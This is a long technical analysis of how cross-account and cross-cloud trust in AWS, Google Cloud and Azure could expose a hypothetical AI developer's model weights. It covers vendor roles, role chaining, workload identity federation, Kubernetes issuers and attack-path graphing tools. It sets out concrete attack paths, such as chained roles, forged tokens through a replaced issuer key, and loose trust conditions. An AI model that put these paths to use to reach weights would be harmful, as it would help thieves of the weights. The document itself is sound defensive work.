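A vendor that checks settings or costs doesn't need to read the contents of model files. AccuKnox's *AWS IAM Permissions Reference* lists 403 permissions for its security scanner and says that the scanner never reads the contents of objects. It describes them all as List, Describe or Get permissions, but that description doesn't rule out reading objects, because `GetObject` is also a Get permission. A customer can check that `GetObject` isn't on the full list.

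DoiT's *Permissions* starts with SecurityAudit and adds permissions such as viewing which AI models are available in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service. Cloudaware provides a template with placeholders for the names of log and billing buckets, so a customer can grant access to only the buckets the vendor needs.

Vendors have a reason to ask for ReadOnlyAccess instead of the narrower ViewOnlyAccess. In a CloudQuery forum discussion, one participant counted 273 services in ReadOnlyAccess and 93 in ViewOnlyAccess, and expected the narrower policy to cause more permission errors for a tool that collects cloud data. ViewOnlyAccess also lacked the Get actions needed to see the details of roles and users. If a vendor's setup fails with ViewOnlyAccess, an engineer may switch to ReadOnlyAccess to stop the errors. A custom policy is better, but someone has to update it when the vendor adds a feature.

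A vendor that searches stored files for personal data needs to read their contents, not just their metadata. Fennick could let it read the buckets that might contain such data, but has little reason to let it search finished weights.

### Keeping vendors out of the weights account

The simplest protection is not to create the monitor role in the weights account, so that the vendor has no role there. For this vendor, that would also satisfy RAND's SL3 ban on third-party services with access to the weights, provided monitor can't read any copies in the training and build accounts.

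Fennick would lose the vendor's monitoring of its most sensitive account. It could replace some of that monitoring by copying the account's logs to a separate account and letting the vendor read them there. The vendor could still raise an alarm about an unusual policy change, but an intruder in the vendor's systems could read only the logs.

The exclusion needs maintenance because some vendors offer to install their role in all of a customer's accounts, including new ones. If Fennick accepted that offer, the weights account could get a vendor role without anyone deciding to add one. Fennick should exclude the account from the automatic setup, check regularly for roles that trust outside accounts, and delete the roles of vendors it no longer uses.

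### Explicit denials

If a vendor must have a role in the weights account, Fennick can block its access to the weights with an explicit denial. Trestman recommends attaching one alongside SecurityAudit. The denial for monitor should cover both reading objects in the weights bucket and decrypting with the weights key. It would still work if AWS added a permission to ReadOnlyAccess or an engineer gave monitor access to more keys.

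A denial attached to the monitor role restricts only that role. If Fennick hires a second vendor, someone has to remember to add the denial to that vendor's role too. A bucket policy that denies reads to everyone except archiver and server would be better, because it would block new vendor roles by default. Fennick would also need the organization-level limits that stop deployer from removing this policy.

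Denying access to the bucket and key doesn't protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Some security vendors inspect machines by copying snapshots of their disks, sometimes to the vendor's own account. A training machine's disk may contain weights, so a role that can copy or share its snapshots could expose the weights without accessing the bucket. Fennick should exclude training machines from snapshot scanning.

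### Scanning inside the customer's account

Fennick could instead run the vendor's scanner on its own machines and send the vendor only the results. An intruder in the vendor's systems would then have no role to use, and the files would stay in Fennick's accounts.

But the scanner is still the vendor's software, and an intruder who could publish an update might run code inside Fennick. This could be worse than a cross-account role if the scanner can read weights and connect freely to the internet. Fennick would have to review updates before installing them, restrict the scanner's outbound traffic and give it a role without access to the weights.

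For an ordinary monitoring product, local scanning is probably more work than it is worth, because a metadata-only role exposes little and needs less upkeep. It makes more sense when a vendor's product has to read sensitive files to do its job. At Fennick, those files might include research documents and training data, but the scanner would still have no reason to read the weights.

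## How far does trust spread across a developer's own cloud accounts?

Fennick can refuse a vendor a role in the weights account, but its own training account has to save finished weights there. Fennick keeps the two accounts separate to contain a breach. By default, an intruder who becomes an administrator of one account has no access to the others. AWS compares this isolation to the isolation between different customers.

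Every role that trusts another account is an exception to the isolation between accounts, and these exceptions can form a chain. If a role in the training account trusts the build account, and a role in the weights account trusts the training account, an intruder in the build account may reach the weights even though no policy in the weights account mentions the build account.

### A chain from the build account to the weights

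Role chaining means using one role's temporary credentials to assume another role. When the roles are in different accounts, AWS evaluates the request in each account and allows it only if both evaluations succeed, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*. The first role's permissions policy must allow it to assume the second role, and the second role's trust policy must allow the first role to do so.

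Suppose Fennick wants to test each new toolkit image with a short training run. It creates a role called launcher in the training account and lets publisher assume it. Some tests start from an existing model, so an engineer also lets launcher assume archiver.

| Hop | Caller's side | Target's side |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit job to publisher (build account) | No AWS permission needed; the job presents its OIDC token | Publisher's trust policy admits toolkit jobs |
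| Publisher to launcher (training account) | Publisher has permission to assume launcher | Launcher's trust policy names publisher |
| Launcher to archiver (weights account) | Launcher has permission to assume archiver | Archiver's trust policy names the whole training account |
| Archiver to the weights | Archiver has permission to read the objects and use the key | The bucket and key policies admit archiver |

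The checks on both sides pass at every hop, so a toolkit job can read the weights. The team that runs the weights account never approved launcher. It trusted the training account when only training jobs used archiver, and a later change to the training account alone opened the path.

If archiver's trust policy named only the role that training jobs use, launcher could not assume archiver. But launcher also starts training jobs, so an intruder who chose the image for a job could run code with the training role's access. The earlier path through a replaced image works in much the same way, and it doesn't require any role in the build account to assume one in the training account. Fennick therefore has to map who can control the code that jobs run, as well as which roles can assume which others.

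The two-sided check has an exception within a single account. AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* explains that if a role's trust policy directly names a principal in the same account, that principal needs no separate permission to assume the role. SpecterOps, however, describes both sides as necessary even within one account. If AWS's explanation, last revised in 2023, is still correct, a graph built on SpecterOps's rule would omit some real edges.

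### The one-hour limit

AWS limits a chained session to one hour, even if the role's own maximum is 12 hours, according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*. A request for a longer session fails. In the example, the limit applies to launcher and archiver but not to publisher, because the job assumes publisher with an OIDC token rather than another role's credentials.

Like other short lifetimes, the limit does little against an intruder who still controls an earlier link in the chain. Someone with a 12-hour publisher session could repeat the chain every hour.

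AWS also automatically renews the credentials of a machine's own role, so an intruder on a training machine could request a new archiver session whenever the old one expired.

A role can renew its own session if its trust policy lets the role assume itself. An intruder who stole one archiver session could then keep requesting new ones without going back to the training account. Archiver doesn't need this ability, so Fennick should make sure the role's trust policy doesn't allow it.

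The limit also has no effect if the bucket and key policies name the training role directly, because a training job could then read the weights without assuming a second role.

### Trust in a whole account

An AWS trust policy can name an account by its number followed by `:root`. This entry covers every principal in that account that has permission to assume the role, not just the root user. AWS describes it as delegating authority to that account. Anyone who can write permission policies in the training account can therefore decide who uses archiver, and at Fennick that includes deployer.

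The simplest way to narrow the grant is to name one role. AWS links the entry to that role's internal ID, so if someone deletes the role and creates another with the same name, the new role has no access.

Teams that often rebuild their roles may find this inconvenient and can instead trust the account, with a condition on the role's name or path (a prefix that groups roles, like a folder). A rebuilt role still meets the condition, but so does any role that an intruder creates with a matching name or path. Conditions on tags likewise depend on who can set the tags, and a tag set at the start of a session overrides the role's own.

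Trusting only one named role may protect less than it appears to. Token Security's *Secure Cross-Account Access is Tricky. Four Common Dangerous Misconceptions* (2025) argues that trusting one principal effectively means trusting its whole account, because the trusting account can't control how the other account protects that principal. This holds for the training account's administrators, who could give themselves permission to assume the training role, but it is too strong for everyone else, since naming one role still excludes an intruder with few permissions.

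Token Security, which sells identity security software, also recommends that less secure accounts never have access to more sensitive ones. Fennick breaks this rule by design, but it could reverse the direction of access. A job in the weights account could collect finished weights from the training account and deliver earlier weights when researchers need them. Then no role in the weights account would have to trust the training account.

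An administrator of the training account could still steal any model stored there at the time, but not the rest of the collection. This setup requires running an extra service and causes some delay for researchers. The job should copy the files without loading them, because some model formats can run code when opened.

### Trust in any principal of the organization

AWS customers usually group their accounts into an organization, which has one management account and any number of member accounts. A trust policy can test whether the caller belongs to the organization, and the effect depends on where the test appears.

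AWS's example uses the test in a deny rule, which rejects callers from outside the organization but grants nothing to those inside. Such a rule is a useful safeguard for archiver. If an engineer instead writes an allow rule that covers any principal and adds the same test, callers from every account in the organization can use the role, provided their own account permits it. A test account created next year would qualify automatically, as would the accounts of a company that Fennick bought and added to the organization.

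Fennick can narrow the grant with a condition on the organizational unit, a group of accounts within the organization. The condition still admits any account that someone later moves into the unit, so for a role that can read weights, Fennick should name the calling role.

### The default administrator role

When a customer creates a member account through AWS Organizations, AWS by default adds a role named OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which trusts the management account. According to AWS, the role has full administrative permissions, so anyone in the management account who is allowed to assume it has full administrative access to the member account. AWS says an existing account that joins by invitation doesn't get the role unless someone creates it.

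If Fennick created its weights account this way, the role is probably still there. Fennick could let only a small group assume it and require multi-factor authentication. It could also restrict the IP addresses from which people may assume the role, although that wouldn't restrict where they use the credentials afterwards.

Deleting the role doesn't necessarily remove the management account's access. If the customer has turned on centralized root access, someone with suitable credentials from the management account can still open a root session in a member account, according to AWS's *Assume Root into Organization Member Account*. The management account's administrators can also change the organization-level denials that protect the weight store. An attack graph should therefore show an edge from those administrators to the weights.

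SpecterOps built a demonstration organization that shows how someone might get from a development account to the management account. A user in the development account could replace the code of one function. From there, a path led through a build machine to the staging account, then production and finally the management account. The roles along the way had reasonable-looking conditions, including an external ID, but the build machine's role could read that ID from a parameter store. SpecterOps designed the path, although its researchers say they have encountered every step in real environments. At Fennick, someone who had reached the management account could use the default administrator role to enter the weights account.

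### Deployment services with a role in every account

CloudFormation StackSets can deploy the same stack to many accounts at once. In the self-managed version, the customer creates an execution role in each target account. AWS's template for this role permits every action on every resource and trusts the whole administrator account, from which the customer runs the deployments. AWS's *Grant self-managed permissions* tells customers to reduce the permissions afterwards, but this step is easy to forget because deployments work without it.

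Fennick could make the execution role trust only one role in the administrator account, and limit the execution role's permissions to the types of resource it needs to deploy. It could also leave the execution role out of the weights account.

In the service-managed version, AWS creates the roles, and customers can have it add them to future accounts automatically. The management account can appoint up to five member accounts as delegated administrators. AWS warns that these have full permission to deploy to accounts in the organization and the management account cannot restrict them to particular organizational units. If Fennick's platform team had a delegated administrator account, an intruder in it could deploy a stack that created an administrator role in the weights account, much as UNC6426 did within its victim's account.

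An organization-level denial could stop the deployed stack from changing the policies on the weight store, as long as the denial doesn't exempt the deployment service's role. Fennick should either appoint no delegated administrators or protect their accounts as carefully as the weights account.

### Inherited permissions on Google Cloud and Azure

On AWS, organization-level policies can only restrict access, so wide access comes from roles and policies in the individual accounts. On Google Cloud and Azure, an administrator can grant access high in the resource hierarchy, and everything below inherits it.

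Google Cloud arranges resources in a tree, with an organization at the top, then folders, then projects. Suppose Fennick lets a data team read stored objects throughout one folder, and someone later moves the project that holds the released weights into it. The project inherits the folder's grant, so the team can then read the weights, and Google requires no separate permission to use the encryption key. The project's own policy doesn't list the inherited grant, so the project's administrators can't remove it there. Fennick would have to remove the grant from the folder, move the project out, or add a deny policy, which overrides the grant.

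In Azure's tree, management groups contain subscriptions, which are roughly equivalent to AWS accounts. A role assignment on a management group applies to every subscription below it. Some storage management roles don't include permission to read the data, but their holders can retrieve the storage account's access keys, which do allow it. A global administrator in Entra can also take control of access assignments at the top of the tree.

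A reviewer on either cloud therefore has to check the grants at every level above the weights. People who can move a project or subscription also belong in the attack graph, because moving it changes which grants it inherits.

### A hub account in the UK government

*Cross-Account Trust Relationships* (2026), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), describes a real platform with several of these grants. The platform gives local government staff temporary AWS accounts for experiments. A hub account manages these sandboxes, and each sandbox contains four kinds of role.

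| Role in each sandbox | Who can use it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke role | One intermediate role in the hub account | Running the sandbox |
| OrganizationAccountAccessRole | The management account | Full administration |
| Control Tower role | Control Tower, AWS's service for setting up accounts | Provisioning |
| StackSets role | The hub account | Deploying stacks |

The spoke role trusts only one other role, but several of the platform's functions share that intermediate role. An intruder who controlled any of these functions could therefore reach every sandbox through a chain of two roles.

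Five more roles let GitHub jobs deploy to the hub. CDDO notes that each accepts jobs from only one repository, but the trust policies use a repository-wide wildcard, so they also accept jobs from unreviewed branches. One of these repositories deploys the component that creates stacks in the sandboxes. Anyone who can create a branch there could probably reach all the sandboxes by changing that component.

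The hub also has access to the management account, where its functions can query costs, register accounts and move accounts between organizational units. Moving an account changes which organization-level policies apply to it. At Fennick, a role with this power could remove the weights account's protection by moving the account, without editing any deny rules.

CDDO exempts certain roles from its organization-level denials by matching their names, whichever account they are in. One pattern covers every role whose name starts with the platform's prefix. Unless another rule prevents it, someone who can create roles in a sandbox could choose a matching name and avoid the denials. An exemption at Fennick should specify one exact role in one account.

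The documentation's details may be unreliable. CDDO's *Documentation Index* (2026) labels the documentation as the output of a prompt, and the number of sandboxes rises from 110 to 240 between pages dated four days apart. The platform is also unlikely to hold model weights, but it uses AWS's standard account-management tools, so it is still a plausible guide to what an AI developer might find in its own accounts.

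### Should one account manage the others?

A hub account reduces the number of trust relationships to review. Ten accounts can have 10 × 9 = 90 one-way trust relationships, but only nine if the hub alone can enter the others. One team can create all nine from the same template. An unexpected role is then easier to notice. But an intruder who takes over the hub can also enter the other nine accounts.

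Even a hub that only reviews security creates some of this risk. Token Security's *AWS Built a Security Tool. It Introduced a Security Risk* (2025) describes a customer whose production and management accounts trusted roles in its development account. The roles belonged to an AWS tool for finding risky trust between accounts. AWS had told customers to install the tool's hub in any account except the management account, without warning them to choose a secure one.

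The permissions Token Security lists would let an intruder find roles, buckets, secret names and key policies, but not read stored files. At Fennick, that would show the intruder the routes to the weights. AWS corrected its instructions in January 2025 and now tells customers to protect the hub account as carefully as the most sensitive account it scans.

Fennick should probably manage its ordinary accounts from a hub and keep the hub's deployment roles out of the weights account. That account rarely changes, so central deployment would save little work. It still needs central review because mistakes in it could otherwise go unnoticed, but the reviewing role only needs to read policies. SpecterOps gives OrganizationAccountAccessRole as an example of the role its mapping tool can use to enter each account. The tool only reads, but anyone who stole its session under that role would have full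 administrator access, so Fennick should create a narrower role for the tool.

Fennick could go further and put the weights account in a separate AWS organization, beyond the control of the main management account and its delegated administrators. It would then have to protect a second management account and maintain a second set of denials. That is a lot of work for a small company, but it may be worthwhile for a developer that expects state-backed attackers and already has hundreds of accounts under one organization.

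## How does one cloud come to trust workloads in another?

A separate AWS organization would not protect the copy of the weights that Fennick keeps in its second cloud. It needs a copy there because serving machines load the model into their chips' memory, and fetching a terabyte from another cloud whenever a machine started would be slow and expensive. Some developers also train in several clouds to get enough chips, and a training job that moves to another cloud needs the latest weights there.

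AI developers have announced arrangements of this kind. In October 2025 Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's TPU chips, alongside Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. In November it committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity on Microsoft's Azure, and OpenAI, a long-standing Azure customer, announced a $38 billion agreement with AWS. None of these announcements describes how weights move between clouds or which identities can fetch them. Any cloud customer can use the methods below, but we are only guessing that AI developers use them for weights.

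| Route | Signed item | Signer | Fields to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS to Google Cloud, older method | A request that asks AWS to identify the caller | The workload, with its AWS credentials | Account and role |
| AWS to another cloud, outbound token | A token for an AWS role | AWS | Issuer address, audience, and the role in the subject |
| Google Cloud to AWS | A token for a service account | Google | Audience, and the service account in the subject |
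| Azure to AWS | A token for an Azure identity | Microsoft Entra | Issuer address, audience, and the identity in the subject |
| Kubernetes cluster to a cloud | A token for an account inside the cluster | The cluster | Issuer address, audience, and the complete subject |

### From an AWS role to Google Cloud

Suppose Fennick's second cloud is Google Cloud, and a release job in the weights account delivers finished models to a bucket there. In the older method, the job uses its AWS credentials to sign a request to `GetCallerIdentity`, which returns the caller's identity. Google forwards the signed request to AWS, reads the caller's account number, full AWS name and unique identifier from the reply, and then issues a federated token.

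The Google administrator enters the trusted AWS account number during setup. Matan (2023) found in *How Attackers Can Exploit GCP’s Multicloud Workload Solution* that the default settings accepted any role in that account, including read-only, auditor and third-party roles. Another default let every identity in the pool use the chosen service account. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with AWS or Azure VMs* still describes a condition on the caller as optional, and its sample condition accepts every role in the account.

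At Fennick, these defaults would admit the monitoring vendor. Even if `monitor` cannot read any objects in AWS, it can call `GetCallerIdentity`, which requires no permission. An intruder at the vendor could therefore use `monitor` to get a Google token, act as the service account and read any weights that the account can read. Fennick could check every AWS policy without finding this path.

The fix is to grant access to one role, but the administrator has to identify that role precisely. Google Cloud's default mapping keeps the AWS account number and the role's name, while the sample mapping in its AWS guide keeps only the name. If Fennick connected its weights and build accounts to one pool using the sample mapping, a role called `releaser` in the build account would look the same as `releaser` in the weights account. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using Workload Identity Federation*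 recommends a single provider per pool, which avoids this confusion.

The guide also shows how to grant access to one AWS machine by its ID, taken from the session name. AWS sets that name when a machine uses its own role, but someone who assumes a role directly chooses the name and could apparently enter the approved machine's ID. Fennick should therefore check the role as well.

Anyone who can edit the provider can gain access through it. Matan describes an attacker replacing the trusted AWS account number with their own and then signing in through the existing grants. Google advises customers to keep all pools in a dedicated project and limit which AWS accounts and issuers a provider may trust. An attack graph needs a privilege edge from everyone who can edit the provider to the copy of the weights.

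### AWS's outbound tokens

AWS launched a newer method, outbound identity federation, on 19 November 2025, according to AWS News Blog's *Simplify access to external services using AWS IAM Outbound Identity Federation* (2025). When a customer turns it on for an account, AWS gives that account its own issuer address. A permitted role can then request a signed token whose subject is the role's full name. The token lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most.

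AWS (2025) launched outbound tokens in its commercial, US government and Chinese regions, and AWS (2026) extended them to the European Sovereign Cloud on 18 August. Google accepts both these tokens and the older signed requests. Snowflake's *JWT-based authentication for AWS Workload Identity Federation (General availability)* (2026) recommends the tokens for its data service, which still supports signed requests. In July 2026 Microsoft changed its instructions for AWS workloads, replacing Amazon Cognito with outbound tokens.

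The new method gives AWS administrators more control by letting them limit which roles may request tokens, for which audiences and for how long. AWS does this in its own tool for managing Azure machines, where the *Azure federation role* can request tokens only for the audience that Entra requires. Fennick could let only its release role request tokens, and only for the address of its Google provider. But if Google still accepted the older signed request from the whole account, monitor could keep using that.

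The receiving cloud also has to check the issuer address against a list of trusted addresses before it downloads the keys. Otherwise an attacker could set up their own issuer and sign any token they liked.

AWS's sample token identifies the role by name and contains no permanent ID. If someone deleted the release role and created another with the same name, Google would probably accept the new one. The older method returns a unique ID that Google can check. Callers can add their own tags to a token, so Fennick shouldn't grant access based on a tag unless it controls who can set that tag.

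Turning off outbound federation in an emergency doesn't cancel existing tokens, according to AWS's *DisableOutboundWebIdentityFederation*. Fennick would also have to block the role on Google's side.

### Google and Microsoft identities on AWS

Fennick's current design works in the other direction. A serving machine on Google Cloud gets a signed token for its service account and exchanges it for the server role, much as a GitHub job would. AWS recognizes Google as an issuer without registration. Google's issuer is shared, so the server role's trust policy has to check the token's subject, which contains the service account's permanent number.

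AWS's condition names are confusing. In its instructions for Google workloads, `aud` matches the token's `azp` field (the authorized party), while `oaud` matches the token's actual audience. An engineer who puts the expected audience under `aud` will probably lock the machine out, which is safe. But testing only `oaud` would admit strangers, because they can request tokens with the same audience.

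Even an exact subject identifies a service account, not a particular machine or program. Google can create a default service account for machines in a project, but AWS recommends using a dedicated one. If Fennick's serving machines used the default, an unrelated test machine with the same account could assume the server role, as could anyone with permission to impersonate that account. A condition on Fennick's Google organization number would not exclude them, because they are all inside the organization.

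Microsoft's issuer address contains the ID of the customer's Entra tenant (the customer's own directory of identities), so checking the issuer excludes other Microsoft customers. But a policy that checks only the issuer and audience can still admit unrelated identities in the same tenant. Fennick should also check the subject, which for a managed identity contains its object ID. The correct audience depends on the version of the access token, so a policy can stop working when the version changes. The engineer who repairs it should correct the expected audience rather than delete the check.

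### Kubernetes clusters as issuers

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. A cluster can sign tokens for its own workloads. Each token's subject contains a service account and its namespace, a named division of the cluster. The token for Fennick's serving software might have the subject `system:serviceaccount:serving:loader`.

If the trust policy for the server's role checked only the cluster's issuer address and audience, a log collector or a researcher's experiment in the same cluster could also assume the role. Requiring an exact subject excludes them, but anyone who can start workloads in the `serving` namespace can normally run one under the `loader` service account, so the attack graph should include those people too.

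Several clusters can also share one identity pool on Google Cloud. Workloads with the same namespace and account name then count as the same identity, even in different clusters. Google Cloud's *Reduce identity sameness risks in multi-tenant fleets* addresses this problem. If Fennick's test and serving clusters shared a pool, an administrator of the test cluster could create a `serving` namespace and a `loader` account and get access to the weights. Separate pools would prevent this.

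The cluster's private signing key carries the same forgery risk as a CI provider's key. Anyone who stole it could forge a token for `loader` that worked wherever a cloud trusts the cluster. When customers run their own clusters, the key is usually a file on the machines that control the cluster. In a managed service, the cloud provider normally keeps it.

An attacker can get the same power without stealing the private key. The receiving cloud checks signatures with public keys downloaded from an address the issuer specifies. Someone who controls that address can add their own public key and sign tokens with the matching private key. In Google's example, an attacker reconfigures a load balancer in front of the issuer so that requests for the keys go to a malicious server. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers* sets no limit on the number of keys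 Google Cloud downloads, so the attacker could leave the real ones in place. Legitimate workloads would then keep running, and no outage would reveal the change.

Google can download an issuer's configuration document and public keys only if they are publicly readable, so teams that run their own clusters sometimes put them in a public bucket. Suppose Fennick keeps this bucket in the build account and `publisher` can write to it. A toolkit job could then use `publisher` to add its own public key, sign a token as `loader` and assume `server`. No trust policy would mention the toolkit repository, and a reviewer might ignore the bucket because everything in it is public. Fennick should restrict write access to the bucket as tightly as access to the issuer's private key.

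Google also lets customers upload up to eight public keys directly. This removes the need for a public address, but someone has to update the keys whenever the cluster changes them. Anyone who can edit the provider can still replace the keys.

### The weaker cloud sets the protection

Fennick may protect the original weights on AWS with a strict bucket policy and a key policy that admits only archiver and server, but neither policy applies to the copy on Google Cloud. An identity needs only read permission on the bucket to read that copy, and it may inherit that permission, so a thief will choose the Google Cloud copy because it is easier to steal.

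Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of theft is 1% on AWS and 3% on Google Cloud, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that the model is stolen from at least one cloud is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%. If Fennick spent heavily and cut the AWS risk to 0.1%, the total would still be about 3.1%. Halving the Google Cloud risk instead would bring it down to about 2.5%. Once one cloud is much safer than the other, further work on it barely lowers the total risk.

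If `server` can read the whole weights bucket on AWS, an intruder on a serving machine in the second cloud could also copy Fennick's unreleased models. Fennick should limit `server` to the released models that those machines need.

As with the training account, reversing the direction of access would be safer. If the release job in the weights account replaced server, AWS would not have to trust any identity on Google Cloud, and the job would need permission only to add files to the Google bucket. Fennick would have to decide in advance which models each location needs, but that seems like little extra work for a developer with only a few releases a year.

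### SPIFFE

Each of these routes has its own token format and conditions, so a developer with clusters in several clouds has many chances to get one wrong. SPIFFE, the open standard that Avirneni proposed using for build jobs, gives workloads identities in the same format everywhere. For example, in the ID `spiffe://fennick.example/serving/loader`, `fennick.example` names the trust domain, which is the set of workloads under one authority.

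SPIRE, the standard's reference software, runs a server for the trust domain and an agent on each machine. The server checks the machine, perhaps using a document from its cloud provider. The agent then checks the workload, for example by its Kubernetes account or a hash of its container image. If the results match an entry that an administrator registered, the workload receives either a certificate for direct connections or a signed token that a cloud can exchange for credentials.

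The image check could block Fennick's longer path from the toolkit repository. A replaced image would have the wrong hash, so a training job running it wouldn't get the identity it needs to assume archiver. This works only if toolkit jobs cannot register new hashes. Fennick would also have to approve a hash for every legitimate update.

Avirneni supports his case for SPIFFE with sample policies and a feature comparison, but no experiment. A SPIRE server also has a signing key, and outside clouds still need its public keys. Anyone who controlled the signing key, or the public keys those clouds receive, could forge identities across the trust domain, which might cover more workloads than a single cluster.

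Segat's 2026 paper compares SPIRE with workload identity federation. Two SPIRE domains federate by exchanging public keys, so each can verify every identity the other issues. Segat describes this as trusting an entire domain. The receiving workload can still refuse particular IDs, but it relies on the other domain to assign them correctly. Workload identity federation lets the receiving cloud test individual claims in a token, but that cloud cannot inspect the workload behind the token.

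Segat wants to combine these strengths by adding token exchange and remote attestation to SPIRE. Remote attestation would let a workload in one cloud send evidence about itself for a verifier to check before the other cloud trusts the workload. He would also record the shared keys on a distributed ledger so that no single member controlled them. The paper presents a design and an evaluation plan, but Segat has not built or evaluated the system.

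He designed it for organizations that need to connect without arranging trust in advance. A weight store needs the opposite, since Fennick knows exactly which few workloads should have access. Remote attestation would be valuable there because it might detect altered serving software before the weights leave AWS. Segat thinks attestation may be the hardest part to build.

### Credential brokers

SPIFFE identifies a workload but does not decide what it may do. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (Avirneni, 2025) proposes a credential broker to make that decision. A workload sends its identity to the broker, which applies a policy and issues a short-lived credential if the request passes. The policy can use facts not in the token, such as whether someone approved this particular release. At Fennick, a broker could deny a serving machine access to a model until two people had approved the model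 for that cloud.

The main objection is that a central broker must be able to issue every credential it might hand out. An intruder who controlled Fennick's broker could request the archiver's and server's credentials without approval. Avirneni acknowledges that a compromised or misconfigured broker becomes a single point of failure, and that a central one must stay available for jobs to run. He suggests placing brokers next to trusted workloads and limiting their network exposure. He did not build or test a broker, so the paper cannot show whether the extra checks would prevent more thefts than adding a new target would cause.

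A local broker can be less powerful if it passes the workload's own signed token to AWS, which would still check the subject against the role's trust policy. An intruder in that broker could misuse the tokens passing through it but could not create one for another workload. However, a workload could skip both the broker and the approval by sending its token directly to AWS. Fennick could probably prevent this by having the trust policy accept requests only from the broker's network address, as long as workloads couldn't send requests from that address themselves.

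Fennick already depends on central services, including AWS's token service and GitHub's issuer, but a central broker would add another, which Fennick's own staff would have to protect. For a single route between two clouds, a release job with one exact grant is simpler and probably safer. A developer with dozens of clusters might reasonably use a broker for ordinary services but give it no role that can read weights.

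## How do attack-path tools represent trust that crosses organizations?

Fennick's weight store depends on trust in GitHub jobs, a monitoring vendor, sister accounts and machines on Google Cloud. An attack-path tool can help a defender find the routes this trust creates. It reads the policies in a customer's accounts, builds an attack graph from them, and searches it for paths to whatever the customer wants to protect.

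The tool signs in with Fennick's credentials, so it can read the monitor role's trust policy but nothing in the vendor's accounts. It can record that Fennick trusts the vendor, but not which of the vendor's employees, servers or build jobs could use that trust. AWS requires both companies to grant permission, but only the vendor can read the permissions on its side, and it can change them without telling Fennick.

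### Three ways to draw an outsider

| Approach | What the graph contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the outsider out | Only principals and resources in the accounts the tool has read | No path can start with the outsider |
| Add a placeholder | One node for the outside account or service, with nothing inside it | The graph shows what the outsider could reach, but not who could take over the outsider |
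| Read both platforms and join them | Real nodes at both ends, such as a repository and the role it can use | The customer needs access to both platforms |

Leaving the outsider out is risky because a missing edge looks the same as a safe design.

Cartography, an open-source tool that combines data from many platforms in one graph, uses placeholders for accounts outside the scan. Its *AWS Schema* has a `foreign` label for these accounts, such as one that a customer's role trusts. The label depends on what the customer chose to scan, not on who owns the account. If Fennick forgot to scan its own training account, Cartography would label it `foreign`, just like the vendor's account.

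An attack path can also start at a placeholder for an outside organization. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) shows one in BloodHound Enterprise, SpecterOps' commercial product, where the graph starts at an external vendor and traces what an intruder there could reach. This approach suits Fennick's monitoring vendor. Fennick can't check whether anyone at the vendor currently has permission to use monitor, but an intruder who took over the vendor's account could grant themselves that permission, so the graph should treat the request as allowed on the vendor's side.

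Joining two platforms gives the most detail, but Fennick can do it only where it administers both, as it does for its GitHub organization, its sister accounts and its Google Cloud projects. This excludes the vendor and strangers' repositories on GitHub, which matter if a trust policy is loose enough to admit them.

### Recorded trust and usable trust

AWSHound, the free collector that SpecterOps released in August 2026, evaluates AWS policies offline and passes the results to BloodHound, SpecterOps' graph tool. SpecterOps counts 156 kinds of edge in AWSHound. Only 36 are traversable, which means BloodHound's path search follows them. The other 120 record facts that a defender can look up.

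If a role's trust policy names a principal, AWSHound records an `AWS_Trusts` edge. This edge is not traversable, because the principal may have no permission to assume the role. AWSHound adds a traversable `AWS_CanAssumeRole` edge only if both the trust policy and the principal's permissions allow the request. A path search at Fennick would therefore not go directly from a role in the training account to archiver if archiver trusts that role but the role has no permission to assume archiver.

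The rule works well when AWSHound has read both accounts. AWSHound can't read the monitoring vendor's account, so the monitor role's trust presumably appears only as an `AWS_Trusts` edge. A path search starting from the vendor would then find nothing, even if the vendor's service used the role every hour. SpecterOps keeps the `AWS_Trusts` edges so that defenders can list the roles that trust an outside account, whether or not anyone can currently use them. Fennick should query for those roles as well as running the path search.

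BloodHound had a similar problem with Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service for company networks. Active Directory groups domains into forests, and one forest can trust another. BloodHound used to draw trust within a forest and trust between forests as the same kind of edge, and SpecterOps, its developer, admits that its own staff sometimes confused the direction. SpecterOps' *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2025) describes replacing this edge with a traversable one for trust within a forest and a non-traversable one for trust between forests. BloodHound's reference page for trust between forests says that the tool adds separate traversable edges if the settings allow abuse. But the page also lists the basic edge as traversable, so customers should check how their version treats it.

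The tools also draw trust edges in different directions. Cartography's run from the role to the principal it trusts, while BloodHound's run in the direction an attacker would move. A team that copied Cartography's data into BloodHound would have to reverse the trust edges from Cartography.

SpecterOps says BloodHound's shortest-path search won't follow AWSHound's non-traversable edges, but SpecterOps's query guide says a custom search can follow any kind of edge if the analyst doesn't specify one. Fennick's analysts should therefore name the edges they want to follow in custom searches, or they may report a recorded trust as a working path.

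### GitHub jobs and AWS roles in one graph

A search of trust policies for outside account numbers would miss GitHub. Trusting GitHub grants external access, but the only account number in the policy is the customer's own. In the sample policy from Datadog Security Labs, the trusted party is an identity-provider object in the customer's AWS account. Plerion, a cloud security company, noticed this when it listed the outsiders its own roles trusted.

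BloodHound's GitHub extension fills part of this gap. SpecterOps' *GH_CanAssumeIdentity* defines a traversable edge from a GitHub repository, branch or deployment environment to an AWS role or an Entra federated credential. According to SpecterOps, an attacker who can run jobs at the GitHub end of the edge can get a token that the cloud will accept.

An index from SpecterOps lists other edges in the extension that help show who could run those jobs. `GH_CanCreateBranch` identifies the GitHub roles that can create branches in a repository, `GH_CanEditProtection` those that can change or remove branch protection, and `GH_CanPwnRequest` those that can exploit an unsafe workflow to run their own code. At Fennick, such edges could lead from an engineer's GitHub account to deployer, and from there to the policies on the weight store.

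SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) uses the UNC6426 intrusion to explain why the company calls GitHub an interchange between systems. It also describes a path that SpecterOps staff have seen in authorized test attacks. Control of a developer's computer led to control of a repository, which could use a cloud role to change software that other systems received. The GitHub extension was in early access when SpecterOps announced it in March 2026.

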